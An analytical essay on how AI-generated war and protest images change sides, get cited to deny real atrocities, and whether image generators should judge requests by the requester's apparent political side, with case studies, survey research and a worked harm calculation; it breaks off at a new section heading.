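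People do the same thing with real footage, which limits what a generator can achieve by refusing. *Many viral fakes after Israel's attack on Iran* (De Graaf and Wagner, 2025) examined a genuine video of missiles in the night sky that some X users said showed Israel attacking Iran and others said showed Iran attacking Israel. The video most likely came from an Iranian attack in October 2024, and people had since used it to illustrate fighting between India and Pakistan. Euronews (2026) reported that in March 2026 more than 4 million people viewed footage of a "strike on Tel Aviv" that actually showed football fans celebrating in Algeria. If every generator had refused to draw a ruined Tel Aviv, some of the people who posted the AI videos would probably have found an old clip instead.

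### All Eyes on Rafah

The most widely shared AI image of the war in Gaza spread beyond its maker's control but continued to support her cause. In February 2024, a World Health Organization representative said that "all eyes" were on Rafah, a city in southern Gaza where more than a million displaced people were sheltering. Zila AbKa, a science teacher and pro-Palestinian activist in Malaysia, asked Microsoft's Image Creator for a picture of a camp in which white tents spelled out "All eyes on Rafah". According to Michigan Public's *‘All eyes on Rafah’ is the Internet's most viral AI image* (2024), she added one watermark with her name and another identifying the picture as AI-generated. She posted it on 14 February in a Facebook group for Malaysian AI artists and mostly forgot about it.

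On 26 May an Israeli airstrike killed dozens of people in Rafah. The next day a very similar image began to spread on Instagram, but with snow-capped mountains behind the tents and without either of AbKa's watermarks. Amirul Shah, a Malaysian student, had posted it as a template that other users could share with one tap. More than 47 million accounts did so, according to DW's *'All eyes on Rafah'* (2024).

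AbKa believes that Shah cropped her picture just above the watermarks and used AI to extend the background. Shah says he generated his own and had never seen hers. AbKa's explanation seems much more likely, because the lettering and the tents beside it are identical in both pictures, and NPR's reporters tried dozens of times to make a similar picture with Microsoft's tool and never got close.

At first it bothered AbKa that her picture had lost its credit and AI label. Then she decided that if the aim was to spread awareness, she should probably thank whoever had done it. Shah told NPR that he too had wanted justice for the Palestinians. A system that inferred AbKa's side from her request would have correctly predicted the picture's main use, even though a stranger posted it to an audience she had never imagined.

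Supporters of Israel responded with their own pictures. The best known shows a Hamas gunman standing over a baby beside the words "Where were your eyes on October 7?", a reference to the 2023 attack in which about 1,200 people in Israel died. DW noted that its colours and composition resembled those of the Rafah image. Israel's official X account shared a version, according to JTA, a Jewish news agency. World Israel News credits the picture to an Israeli called Benjamin Jamon, while Ynetnews credits a group called Diploact. Instagram removed the picture and later restored it, and Meta told reporters the removal was an accident, according to TIME.

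Jamon said people had shared his picture about 500,000 times before it disappeared, which is roughly 1% of the original's shares. JTA also found that none of the pro-Israel replies came close to the original.

The people who replied made a new picture that copied the original's format. The original itself would have been hard to use against the Palestinian cause because its slogan, spelled out in tents, fills the middle of the frame. Someone could mock the picture in a caption, but viewers would still read the slogan. No rule applied to AbKa's request could have prevented the reply, because whoever made the reply could send a separate request to a different generator.

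Felix Simon, a researcher at Oxford, said the picture spread so far partly because of its timing, its simple message and the celebrities who shared it. He added that platforms are less likely to remove a picture with no gore in it. Some pro-Palestinian critics disliked the picture because, without gore, it left out what was happening to people in Rafah.

### What viewers bring to a picture

Psychologists were studying how people with opposed politics see the same material long before image generators existed. The experiment closest to reframing is in *'They Saw a Protest'*, by Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2011). Participants watched a video of a demonstration and imagined that they were jurors in a lawsuit. The protesters were suing the police for breaking up the demonstration, and the police claimed that the protesters had threatened people and blocked the way into a building. Half of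 the participants believed that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic. The other half believed that the protesters were outside a military recruitment centre, protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that made gay members of the US armed forces hide their sexuality.

Everyone watched the same footage, but what they reported seeing varied with their values and with where they were told the protest took place. Among people who valued tradition, authority and duty to the group, 39% reported seeing the protesters block pedestrians at the abortion clinic and 74% at the recruitment centre. Among those who valued equality and personal choice, the figures were 76% at the clinic and 45% at the recruitment centre. Changing the description therefore shifted each group's answers to a factual question by more than 30 points, in opposite directions. Some participants may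 have seen the same thing as everyone else and given the answer that suited their verdict, but that may not matter much to someone judging how an image will work as propaganda.

In an older study, *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985), people on both sides thought the same news coverage was biased against them. The researchers recruited 144 Stanford students soon after the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatila refugee camps in Beirut. Of these, 68 described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. They all watched the same 36 minutes of American network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it, then rated the coverage from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour).

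| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias rating (5 = fair) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The students disagreed about what the programmes contained as well as whether they were fair. Such disagreement seems to require strong feeling. The same researchers tried the method after the 1980 presidential election, using articles about it, but few participants still cared and no general pattern appeared. Pictures of a current war should easily provoke strong feeling.

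Political comedy can have the opposite effect and lead viewers to see an opponent's work as friendly to their own side. If viewers saw every opposing image as hostile, nobody would take one over. In *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 American undergraduates a clip from *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative commentator and almost never broke character. Liberals and conservatives found him about equally funny, but the more conservative students were, the more likely they were to think that Colbert only pretended to be joking and meant what he said.

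LaMarre told WNYC Studios that the conservatives knew Colbert was parodying a conservative but believed his real target was liberals. Many journalists had wrongly taken the finding to mean that conservatives had missed the joke. A 1974 study of *All in the Family*, a television comedy about a bigot named Archie Bunker, found something similar. According to The New Republic, prejudiced and unprejudiced viewers found the programme equally funny, but prejudiced viewers were more likely to admire Archie.

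LaMarre and colleagues blame Colbert's deadpan delivery. Jon Stewart, who hosted a similar programme, laughed at himself and commented on his own jokes, which showed viewers where he stood. Colbert gave no such cues, so viewers relied on their own politics. Viewers of a reposted satirical image are in much the same position once its maker's name and comments are gone. However, the study tested only a mock conservative. LaMarre told WNYC that she had not found a conservative satirist who stayed in character well enough for a test in the other direction.

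More recent work suggests that these effects are real but uneven. *Double Standards in Judging Collective Action* (Reimer, Branković and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 2,776 participants said which controversial protest actions they found acceptable. Progressives accepted more actions when they agreed with the cause. Conservatives showed a smaller difference of this kind over abortion and none over police funding, where they found both sides' actions equally unacceptable. The researchers found no consistent favouritism towards protesters of the participant's own class, race or gender. The experiments measured approval rather than what people saw, so the results don't contradict Kahan's, but they are a reason not to assume that opposing audiences are equally biased.

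Background details can also affect how viewers judge the people in a scene. In a survey experiment on Black Lives Matter protests, *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* (2025) found that observers were more likely to call protesters violent when police presence was heavy. A sympathetic requester who asks for rows of riot police to show what the protesters faced may therefore get a picture that makes the protesters look dangerous.

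None of these experiments used generated images. Television news and comedy come with speech and a known source, but a reposted still image may have neither. Viewers' own politics probably have more influence on how they interpret such an image, though this is an inference.

### Features that make takeover easier

Journalists seldom write about images that did not change sides, so the cases above cannot show how often images do. They are more useful as evidence of what makes the change easier.

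Realism clearly helps people who want to pass a picture off as news. The Tel Aviv videos were useful to the Tehran Times only because they looked like drone footage. A picture doesn't have to be very realistic, though. Factnameh describes one of a crashed Israeli fighter jet that supporters of the Iranian government shared despite its ridiculous proportions. There is much less evidence that realism helps an image move from one political side to the other, since Trump could post the golden statue even if nobody believed it was real.

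The evidence that text inside the frame protects an image comes mainly from the Rafah image, so the effect is inferred from one comparison. The position of the text seems to matter. If AbKa is right, a single crop removed the watermarks at the bottom, while the slogan survived because it was the subject of the picture. The text also has to be sincere. The Trump Gaza video contained words too, including a song with the line "Trump Gaza is finally here", but they suited Trump because the makers had written them as a parody of his own publicity. Editing tools can now replace words in a picture, so even a well-placed slogan only makes an image harder to take over.

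Recognisable people can make it easier or harder for the other side to take over an image. Trump had an obvious reason to share a video he starred in, but that is a single case. The trouble Kahan's team had finding footage suggests the opposite effect. Kahan recalled on the Cultural Cognition Project blog that no stock film would pass for both kinds of protest, because people who demonstrate against abortion look very different from those who demonstrate against military recruitment. The team eventually pieced the video together from scenes filmed at a single event in Massachusetts, and checked with judges and lawyers that either story was believable. A picture can plausibly carry fewer captions if it shows recognisable people, clothes or places than if it shows, for example, rubble that could be in almost any city.

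A picture is also easier to reuse if viewers can tell what is happening in it without a caption. This is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because a picture that needs an explanation is not much use to someone who reposts it without one. Viewers who understand the scene may still not know what the maker thought of it. LaMarre's results suggest that they then fill in the answer from their own politics, and the reactions to the Trump Gaza video are consistent with that.

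By most of these standards, another side could easily reuse the mourner's picture of the soldiers, although the uniforms would make it hard to blame a different army.

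## How fakes made in sympathy are used to deny real events

As in the example of the soldiers, an exposed fake can help an army dismiss real photographs. Someone angry about a real killing may make a picture of it or use AI to sharpen a blurry photograph. Once a fact-checker, who may be just as angry, shows that the picture is artificial, the army's supporters can keep citing it.

Parts of this sequence happened several times in 2026. Most cases come from Iran, where security forces killed thousands of protesters in January and the United States and Israel began bombing at the end of February.

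### The morgue at Kahrizak

Many of the protesters' bodies ended up at a forensic centre in Kahrizak, near Tehran, where families came to look for their relatives. The government had shut down the internet, but some footage got out. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Verified footage shows graphic scenes as bodies processed in Tehran morgue* (2026) confirmed three clips that together show at least 40 bodies. Factnameh (2026) confirmed at least 950 bodies at the morgue in two days.

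A widely shared picture of hundreds of bodies piled up in a morgue turned out to be AI-generated. France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026) describes how government supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph of a young woman mourning in the same morgue's courtyard, claiming that her photograph was AI-generated too. They could make this claim without investigating anything, but to answer it, France 24's journalists had to compare the photograph with verified videos and a satellite image. The journalists found the same brown-and-beige wall and white building, and worked out that she had been standing in front of the entrance to a large building with a red roof.

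This case follows the whole sequence, though the fake's origin is uncertain. Its maker probably wanted to publicise the killings, but a government supporter could have made it as bait.

A sympathiser might want an AI-generated picture because it can show a scene that was too dangerous to photograph in full. In *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (2026), Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, an organisation that defends video and photographic evidence of human rights abuses, describes receiving photographs of blood on the pavement in Shiraz. They showed only the ground because the photographers could not risk anyone seeing them with a phone.

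### Enhancing a photograph and generating one

The AI picture of the shooting of Alex Pretti was based on real footage. In late January 2026, immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse. The Department of Homeland Security claimed that he had approached officers with a handgun. The videos show him holding a phone and an agent removing a gun from his belt. Local authorities said the agents shot him after taking the gun.

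The video is blurry at an important moment, and someone seems to have used an AI tool to sharpen a frame of it. Briceño reported in *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (2026) that the result contained Google's SynthID watermark. An AI tool can't recover detail that the camera never recorded, so it fills the gaps with guesses. In the sharpened image, a kneeling agent is missing his head and hands, and a man's boot looks like a rock or a muddy block of ice, according to Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026).

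Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, displayed the picture on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. His office later said that staff had not realised it was edited. The Peninsula's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026) reports that the picture also led some social media users to claim that the phone in Pretti's right hand was a weapon.

A picture that a critic of the shooting had used as evidence therefore also supported the government's story. The person who sharpened the frame may have been a critic too, but sympathy would not have kept the tool from adding false details to the disputed part of the picture. As far as the fact-checks show, the sequence went no further. X users demanded an apology from Durbin, but anyone could compare the picture with several real videos of the shooting.

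An enhanced photograph has an original that may lead back to a real person or event, while a generated picture has none. Alimardani warns that the two are getting harder to tell apart, because ordinary editing software now includes AI retouching and more and more authentic photographs carry some trace of it. A trace of AI is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a photograph, though people who want to dismiss one may still cite it.

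### Eight women

Alimardani's main example is a set of enhanced portraits. On 21 April 2026, hours before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet, President Trump posted pictures of eight Iranian women and asked Iran's leaders to release them. His post included a claim by Eyal Yakoby, an American pro-Israel activist, that Iran's government was preparing to hang them. All eight were real women who had been arrested or had disappeared since the January protests. The pictures were real photographs, but someone had added black backgrounds and smoothed the faces until they looked manufactured.

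Iran's judiciary called the post fake news the same day. It said some of the women were free and the others faced prison at most. Two were out on bail, according to the group Iran Human Rights. But a court had sentenced another, Bita Hemmati, to death in mid-April, and a fourth woman, Mahboubeh Shabani, faced a charge that can carry the death penalty.

The next day Trump announced that Iran had called off the executions. Hours later, the Iranian embassy in South Africa posted eight AI-generated portraits of women in hijab. In the caption, the embassy wrote that these women would be executed the next day, suggested asking Trump for help, and thanked ChatGPT.

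The retouching probably did less damage than Alimardani suggests. In its statement, the judiciary denied the claim about executions and did not mention how the portraits looked. Eight untouched photographs with the same false claim would have given the judiciary nearly the same grounds for denial. But the embassy's joke depended on the portraits looking artificial, so the AI retouching contributed more to the mockery than to the official denial.

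### Fakes from both camps

*AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that by mid-January NewsGuard had identified seven AI videos presented as footage of the Iranian protests, with about 3.5 million views in total. Both supporters and opponents of the government had made them. In one, women smash a vehicle belonging to the Basij, a government paramilitary force. Others show vast rallies in support of the government. Some exaggerated real events. The National reports that, in one apparently genuine case, protesters put up a street sign in honour of Trump, and AI videos then made this look like a national craze.

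The full number of videos must be far higher than seven. DW's *AI fakes and old videos mislead on Iran protests* (2026) describes an AI video of a huge crowd marching at night by the light of their phones. The woman who posted it on Instagram said she had made it because the protests "inspired" her. Her post alone had more than 60 million views, and many people who reposted the video did not label it as AI-generated.

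Alimardani argues that the Iranian state, its opponents in exile and foreign commentators all produce fakes, with incompatible politics but "the same net effect". The government then uses everyone else's fakes to deny everything. The best support for this is an AI video shared by Iran International, an opposition channel, that supposedly showed political prisoners on their way to a military base to serve as human shields. Iran's judiciary exposed the video in a formal statement and used it to dismiss evidence about the treatment of prisoners in general.

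On 9 April Yakoby posted an AI picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as a record of the January killings. A BBC journalist identified it as fake within hours, partly because the Persian shop signs were nonsense, and Yakoby deleted it. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) write in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the government now had a discredited fake to support its claim that all evidence of the January killings was suspect. This example is weaker than the previous one because they don't name an official who used the fake that way.

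"The same net effect" is also slightly overstated. If fact-checkers expose a fake picture of a pro-government rally, nobody gains a reason to doubt photographs of dead protesters, but people might doubt the government's own pictures. An exposed fake mainly helps whoever it accuses. The fakes that help a government deny its crimes are therefore mostly those that accuse it, and people who sympathise with its victims have the most reason to make them.

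The mourner's picture of the soldiers may therefore do more harm to real evidence than the admirer's. The army can blame the mourner's picture on enemy propaganda, but that is harder with a picture its own admirer posted with pride. This difference disappears once someone reposts the admirer's picture without his name. Still, a rule that favors the mourner because of his apparent side would grant the request that the army can more easily exploit.

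Fakes may do some of their damage regardless of whom they accuse. Alimardani quotes someone who replied to genuine footage of Iranian casualties that AI and manipulated headlines had "made me question everything". One reply is weak evidence of a general loss of trust, but psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of the idea.

### Experiments on the liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who named the liar's dividend in 2018, thought the mere possibility of a fake could produce it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) applies this idea to international criminal trials. A commander who appears on video giving an unlawful order can say the voice is cloned, and this claim may help the defence even if the judges don't believe it.

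In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether such claims work on the public. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each experiment used real scandals in which four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Most participants read about a scandal, while 3,467 watched a video of it.

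The researchers then showed participants an invented response from the politician. Four of the experiments compared silence with a false claim that the story or video was fake. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and in the other, they blamed their opponents. Participants then said how willing they were to support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows how much each version raised support compared with silence, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 counts as medium in this field.

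| False claim | After a written report | After a video |
|---|---|---|
| It is hard to know what is true | +0.17 | No significant effect in 2021 or 2022 |
| My opponents are behind this | +0.21 | No significant effect in 2021; +0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, the claims reduced the share of readers who opposed the politician from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Video was much harder to deny, except just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party feeling was high. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen to 8%, from 22% in 2021. Video may therefore have been getting easier to deny even before good video generators existed.

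The remaining experiment compared the false claim about uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial that did not mention fakes. The false claim raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than the apology but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, and the latter difference could be due to chance. Much of the liar's dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit of lying. The researchers also found no drop in trust in the media when they compared the false claims with silence.

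A newer experiment did find a liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, recruited 182 people, mostly students, through German-language social media and a survey platform. In early 2024, each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, accompanied by an allegation that the politician was drunk. They then read either an apology or a false claim that the clip was a deepfake. Participants who read the false claim rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 and 3.01 among those who read the apology.

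Comparing the lie with an apology makes the lie look more effective, because an apology confirms that the politician was drunk. No group saw silence or a plain denial, so this seemingly large effect may mostly reflect the damage done by confessing. The false claim did make people more likely to think the video was manipulated, but in an exploratory analysis this accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings.

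Neither team showed participants an exposed fake before the real evidence. They tested what a liar gains because people know that fakes exist, but not how much more the liar gains when a fake of the same event has been exposed, which is the harm the mourner's picture could do.

### Real photographs denied without a fake

The main objection to blaming sympathisers is that people also deny real photographs when they have no fake to cite. The bombing of a school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a useful test because a fake did exist. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths in the strike on 28 February, most of them children. On 3 March an AI picture appeared on X showing parents leaning over rows of shrouded bodies at a mass funeral. The British MP Zarah Sultana was among those who shared it. Full Fact quoted a forensics expert who noticed identical portraits on several shrouds.

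Malashenko (2026) reports in *Image Of Bodies Wrapped In White Fabric Does NOT Show Mass Funeral* that whoever seems to have posted the picture first later admitted it was made with AI, and said they had shared it "symbolically to reflect the scale of the tragedy". That may well be true, but people who received the picture with a caption about that day's burials had no way of knowing it was meant symbolically.

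Iran's foreign minister had also posted a genuine photograph of rows of newly dug graves. Alimardani and Rigot report that some opposition accounts abroad immediately called it AI-generated. An Indian lawyer claimed instead, in a post with more than 600,000 views, that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. Alt News' *Mass burial of students in Iran* (2026) matched the site to the cemetery in Minab. The photograph was public by 2 March, a day before the earliest known copy of the fake, so the fake probably did not prompt the first accusations, and the claim about Indonesia did not involve AI.

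People can also deny a real event without pointing to a fake, by publishing false forensic analysis of real photographs. On 1 March a strike hit Niloofar Square in Tehran, and Erfan Kouchari photographed the victims for a state-affiliated news agency. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist then posted coloured "heatmaps" of the photographs, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT, and concluded that the photographs were very likely all AI-generated. A forensic heatmap normally highlights irregular parts of a picture. Two specialists told anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, that the posted heatmaps did not look like real forensic ones, and one believed that they were themselves AI-generated. A second photographer had taken pictures of the same scene from another position, seconds after Kouchari. Kouchari published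 his originals beside the heavily edited versions, but wrote that he did not expect this to convince his accusers.

On 9 March another X account claimed that a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran was fake. The account used Error Level Analysis, a real technique that looks for uneven compression in an image, but applied it to a screenshot of an Instagram post. Screenshots add their own compression marks, so the result was not evidence about the original. The thread still had more than 600,000 views. Fewer people would have believed accusations like these before image generators became good, but the accusations don't depend on a sympathiser having made a fake of the event.

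Iran's state broadcaster disputed the evidence from Kahrizak on different grounds. On 18 January it aired a report, "An Autopsy of a Lie", in which a reporter visited the morgue and offered an explanation for the numbers on the body bags. Factnameh thought this was a reply to people who had used those numbers to work out how many had died.

Some people doubt real pictures even when nobody has claimed they are fake. In the tests described in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants wrongly judged about one real picture in five to be AI-generated.

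False accusations of fakery can also fail. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied Sudan, where AI fakes were fairly rare but people often dismissed real material as AI. In July 2023 a politician, Mubarak Ardol, falsely claimed that AI had produced a leaked recording of him. Of 105 of the most-liked comments on his statement, 91% expressed distrust of it and 2% accepted it. Many commenters thought AI could not yet produce the recording's inside jokes and local slang, while others relied on what they knew of his reputation. Popular comments are not a fair sample of the public, and AI can imitate slang much better now, but Mohamed found more broadly that people judged recordings mostly by the source and their own politics.

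### How much the fakes are to blame

On this evidence, sympathetic fakes account for a fairly small part of the denial. Most of the deniers had other arguments available, and in the American experiments a plain denial worked almost as well as a claim of fakery. Alimardani and Rigot, who take the problem seriously, write that AI "does not invent the machinery of denial". The Iranian government had been dismissing evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication for decades before AI could generate photographs.

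The fakes are more to blame for the doubts about the woman at Kahrizak and about the evidence from Iran's prisons, because deniers cited a particular fake in both cases. Citing it let them begin with the true claim that a picture of the abuse was fake. That probably persuades some people who would have ignored a bare denial, but no one has measured how many.

Fakes can also take real evidence out of use without anyone denying that it is real. In March 2026 the largest Dutch news agency, ANP, removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran from its database because it suspected that some were manipulated with AI, DW reported. Many of the others were presumably genuine. The sympathies of the people who altered the pictures are unknown, and the agency would have had the same problem whichever side those people supported.

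Deniers can make their own fakes to expose, so refusing every sympathiser would not stop them. Alimardani and Rigot report that in April 2024 unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a picture of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital in Gaza. Others then circulated the picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. If an image generator judged requests by the requester's apparent side, a propagandist could get a subtler fake by feigning sympathy.

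## How much an apparent side can predict: a worked calculation

Some requesters pretend to be on a side, and strangers reuse images without knowing who requested them. How much this weakens a rule based on the requester's apparent side depends on how often each happens. Published rates for image requests don't seem to exist, but a calculation with invented numbers can still show which rates matter most.

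### The formula

The expected harm of granting a request has two parts:

expected harm = direct misuse + third-party reuse

In symbols, *H*(*s*) = *d*(*s*) + *r*, where *s* is the requester's apparent side, *d*(*s*) is the chance that the requester misuses the picture, and *r* is the chance that someone else does. Only *d* can vary with the side in this formula, because a stranger who finds the picture usually can't tell who requested it. Treating *r* as constant is probably only roughly right.

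Direct misuse comes from both covert operators and sincere requesters. If *q* is the share of requesters who are operators, *o* is the chance that an operator misuses the picture, and *m*(*s*) is the same chance for a sincere requester, then *d*(*s*) = *q* × *o* + (1 − *q*) × *m*(*s*).

The formula gives every harmful use the same weight, regardless of how many people see the picture. If a requester and a stranger both misuse the same picture, that counts as two harmful uses.

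### Ten thousand requests for the soldiers

The numbers below are invented for illustration. Suppose an image generator receives 10,000 requests for the picture of the soldiers. Half read like the admirer's request and seem hostile to the victims, and the other half read like the mourner's. On each side, 1% of requesters are covert operators, who misuse the picture 80% of the time. Sincere requesters misuse it 6% of the time on the admirer's side and 2% on the mourner's. Third parties put 5% of all the pictures to harmful use.

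| Expected harmful uses | Admirer's side | Mourner's side |
|---|---|---|
| By the 50 operators | 40 | 40 |
| By the 4,950 sincere requesters | 297 | 99 |
| By third parties | 250 | 250 |
| Total | 587 | 389 |

The sincere admirers are three times as likely as the sincere mourners to misuse the picture, but a picture from the admirer's side is only 1.5 times as likely to do harm. Third-party reuse accounts for most of the difference. Counting the operators along with the sincere requesters lowers the ratio from 3 to 2.4, and counting third-party reuse as well lowers it to 1.5. If each third-party use did twice as much damage as a direct one, perhaps because more people saw it, the ratio would fall to 1.3.

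A stance rule that refused the admirer's side would prevent 587 of the 976 harmful uses, or 60%. That is only 10 percentage points more than refusing half the requests at random would prevent. The rule would also turn away 5,000 people, about 4,660 of whom would never have misused the picture.

The operators could also prefer one side. If all 100 wrote as mourners, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. But sincere people on the two sides differ threefold in risk, so the sides would be equally risky only if operators made up about 5% of the mourner's side and none of the admirer's.

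### What happens when misusers change their wording

Suppose the 337 people on the admirer's side who would misuse the picture learn about the rule, rewrite their requests to sound like mourners, and all get the picture. The rule still refuses the other 4,663 people on the admirer's side, but this prevents only the roughly 233 harmful uses that third parties would have made of their pictures. The rule then prevents 24% of the harm while refusing 47% of the requests. Refusing the same number of requests at random would prevent about twice as much harm.

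The apparent side has also become misleading. A request that reads like the mourner's is now 2.8 times as risky as one that reads like the admirer's, because the people with bad plans have switched to writing requests like the mourner's.

Probably not every misuser would do this. If only the 40 operators did, the rule would still prevent 56% of the harm. The rule falls behind random refusal once about 31% of the misusers restate their politics. The case for it therefore depends mainly on how many sincere admirers would pretend to grieve to get a picture, which is hard to guess. Harmless admirers might pretend too, and if everyone on that side did, the rule would refuse nobody and prevent no harm.

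An alternative is to give everyone a drawing instead of a photorealistic picture, since a drawing is harder to pass off as a record of a real event. Suppose this halves direct misuse and cuts third-party reuse from 5% to 1%.

| Policy | Harm prevented | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the admirer's side; nobody restates | 60% | 50% |
| Refuse a random half | 50% | 50% |
| Refuse the admirer's side; all 337 misusers restate | 24% | 47% |
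| Give everyone a drawing | 65% | None |

Restating a request would not affect the drawing policy, because both sides get the same thing. But the policy's estimated result depends on generous assumptions. If people misused drawings as often as photorealistic pictures, which is possible for incitement, the policy would prevent 41% of the harm. The table also leaves out the drawback of giving 10,000 people something other than what they asked for.

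### When the side is informative

The stance rule does better under different assumptions. Suppose that there are no operators, that third parties harmfully reuse only 0.5% of the pictures, and that nobody restates their politics. This might describe pictures about an obscure local quarrel that are of no use to strangers. Requests from the admirer's side then lead to 325 harmful uses and those from the mourner's side to 125, so refusing the admirer's side prevents 72% of the harm. If drawings again halved direct misuse and cut reuse by four-fifths, they would prevent only 53%. A company that cared much more about preventing harm than about avoiding refusals would have a decent reason to choose the stance rule in this case.

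The general condition follows from the formula. Write *A* for the admirer's side and *M* for the mourner's. The extra risk of the admirer's side, as a fraction of the risk on the mourner's, is

(*d*(*A*) − *d*(*M*)) ÷ (*d*(*M*) + *r*)

In the first example this is 0.51, and in the second it is 1.6. The side is informative when the difference in the numerator is large compared with the harm in the denominator, which would occur whichever side the requester was on. Operators on both sides and third-party reuse increase the denominator. Restating reduces the numerator and can make it negative. Mistakes by the system also reduce the numerator. If the system misread one request in five on each side, the ratio of 1.5 would fall to about 1.3.

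The requester's side must also add to what the system can judge from the picture alone. It does so only if people on different sides who ask for the same picture would use it differently.

There is evidence that political sides can differ on average. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied Community Notes, the system in which X users write corrections to posts and X publishes those that people with differing views rate as helpful. The researchers inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts they were connected to. Of 19,569 notes rated helpful between January 2023 and June 2024, about 70% were on posts by Republicans, 2.3 times as many as on posts by Democrats. Other ways of inferring party gave ratios of 1.7 and 2.1. Democrats were the larger group in a random sample of posts, so a surplus of Republicans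 on X doesn't explain the result.

A ratio of 2.3 is close to the invented 3, and its political awkwardness is no reason to dismiss it. But it describes posts, many of which presumably contained no picture, let alone one the poster had asked an AI system to make. It also compares American parties, so it is weak evidence about the two sides of a foreign war.

The riskier side may also change. *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation* describes a mathematical model of two players competing for public opinion, in which the player that starts out less popular is more likely to resort to misinformation. If real movements behave like this, a company that based a stance rule on last year's figures could be refusing the wrong side once public opinion shifted. Because this result comes from a model, it is weaker evidence than the counts from X.

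### Why a free declaration carries little information

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. Such statements can still be informative, as *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains with two examples of a worker called Sally and an employer who doesn't know her ability. In the first, Sally would be bored in an easy job if she were able and miserable in a demanding one if she weren't, so she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. In the second, the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it regardless of her ability. She would claim to be able in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

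A stance rule puts requesters in Sally's second position, because it gives everyone who wants the picture of the soldiers a reason to sound like a mourner. Admirers are probably more candid before a company adopts such a rule, so data collected then could make apparent side look more useful than it will be afterwards.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In the cases in between, where their interests differ somewhat, the sender reveals only a range that contains the truth. Under certain assumptions, the receiver does better as their interests become more alike. For example, someone who asks for a poster for a vigil, and gets a picture that is obviously a poster, has little to gain by lying about the vigil. A statement of purpose is therefore more believable when the system uses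 it to decide what kind of picture to make than when the system uses it to decide whether to make one at all.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem in automated decisions. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who hear about this can fill an attic with unread books. In the mathematical version, one player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other then changes their own features if they would gain more from acceptance than they would lose by the change. Writing one sentence about grief takes almost no effort, so nearly anyone who wants the picture enough to misuse it would gain by adding the sentence.

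The features of the picture are harder to give up. Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer who removes a malware link from a message loses the purpose of sending it. Similarly, someone who wants to pass off a picture of the soldiers as news can easily drop the praise for the army, but not the realistic street or the real uniforms. If a reuse rule leads that person to ask for a cartoon instead, they avoid a refusal by asking for a less dangerous picture. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies such cases, where a change made to satisfy a rule can also improve the outcome the rule is about. Rewriting the admirer's politics does not make the picture any less dangerous.

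A company could try to keep its stance rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. A refused admirer could work out this one by sending the request again while expressing different political views.

The best defense of the stance rule is that people are more honest than these models assume. Farrell and Rabin themselves note that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests. Many admirers of an army would find it humiliating to write as though they were grieving for its victims. That humiliation might keep the share of misusers who restate below 31%, but it would not deter an operator who writes in other people's voices for a living.

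Sincere people who are wrongly refused also have to reword their requests. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives the example of Black activists who have to rewrite harmless posts that are censored for mentioning terms associated with race. Under a stance rule, a historian who quotes an army's propaganda might have to do the same, and people who write in a second language would probably find it hardest to guess which phrase caused the refusal.

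### What a costly signal adds

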